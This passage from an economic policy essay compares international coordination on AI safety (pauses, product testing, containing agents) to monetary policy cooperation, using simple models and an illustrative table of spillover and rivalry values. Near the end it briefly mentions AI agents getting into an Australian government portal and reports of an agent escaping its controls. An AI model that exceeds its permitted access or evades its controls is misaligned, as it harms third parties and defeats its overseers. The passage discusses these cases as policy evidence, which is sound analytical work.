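In Rogoff's warning about cooperation, workers were outside the deal and anticipated inflation. The equivalent group in AI would be the developers, who decide years ahead how many chips to buy and how much to spend on research.

The parallel is closest for a pause that governments can renegotiate. A government that restarts development alone risks setting off a race, so it has a reason to wait. Two governments that meet regularly can agree to restart together, without fearing a race, whenever the economic cost of the pause becomes unpopular. Developers who expect this will keep buying chips and preparing their next models during the pause, so the restart will be faster and more dangerous. Committing to a fixed length or to published conditions for restarting would help, just as a commitment to low inflation would in Rogoff's model.

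Cooperation would raise the risk only if developers responded by adding more risk than the cooperation had removed. In Gan's simulation of more productive safety research, companies sped up but the risk still fell.

Cooperation among developers can also do harm directly. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on Tan's model, considers developers who pair up to share intellectual property and work jointly. The chance that a system is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year and working together brings deployment forward from four years to three, the chance of failure rises from 14% to 22%. The partners may still profit, because most of the extra danger falls on others. The paper concludes that such deals increase the total expected damage unless the partners pay a fee for the danger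 they add. A treaty that encouraged joint research without separating safety work from capability work could have the same effect.

Third countries might undo an agreement between the two leaders. In Gan's simulation, the follower needs about twice its original lag to catch up with a leader that has stopped. At that ratio, a third country 18 months behind would catch up after 36 months, just as the longest useful pause in his agreement game would end. The leaders would then have to admit it to the agreement, block its access to chips or give up the pause. Few countries are that close to the frontier now, but there may be more if the leaders publish more.

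If the two main producers slow down together, countries that only buy AI will wait longer for it and may pay more, as they would under a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A safety agreement could therefore increase the market power that Korinek wants cooperation to reduce. An estimate that counts only the gains of the countries that sign would leave out both this loss to other countries and their benefit from greater safety.

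### Which AI rules resemble monetary policy

The small macroeconomic estimates are most relevant to ordinary safety rules. A test that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice mainly protects the people who use it, so their own government has good reason to require the test. The cost to developers is modest, so few would become much less competitive with foreign rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* likewise recommends different policies for different dangers, such as platform liability for misinformation and international coordination on biosecurity.

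The table applies the formulas to three kinds of rule. The values of θ and r are guesses meant to show how much the type of rule matters. Welfare is in units of h²/c, but h would be much larger for the last rule than for the first, so only the final column can be compared across rows.

| Rule | Spillover θ | Rivalry r | World, separate rules | Gain from coordination | Gain as a share of welfare under separate rules |
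|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing products for harm to users | 0.1 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.8% |
| Containing autonomous agents | 0.5 | 0.2h | 1.76 | 0.49 | 28% |
| Limiting the pace of development | 1 | 0.5h | 1.75 | 2.25 | 129% |

The macroeconomic comparison seems fair for product testing. Countries that set their own tests would lose little, apart from the cost to developers of meeting several sets of requirements, which the formulas leave out. The comparison is a poor guide for limits on pace, because the spillover is strong, rivals watch each other's military strength as well as their sales, and a mistake may be permanent. Climate policy and tariffs are better guides to why the gain from coordinating on pace could be large, though neither can be used to estimate its size. The same features make a pause harder to agree on and easier to break, so governments may not achieve the gain even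 if it is potentially large.

Containing agents lies somewhere between the two. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal, so the danger clearly crosses borders, but a company that contains its agents probably doesn't fall far behind competitors that don't. Containment may even attract customers, in which case r would be negative and separate rules would come closer to the joint rule.

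Incident reports are an exception to the weak spillovers of ordinary rules. A report on how an agent escaped its controls is about as useful to a foreign regulator as to the one that received it, so θ may be close to 1, and the report costs little to write. A country acting alone would probably require reports anyway, for its own protection, but would have less reason to pass them on. An agreement could achieve much of the possible benefit by requiring governments to share the reports they already collect, provided the reports don't reveal secrets a rival could use.
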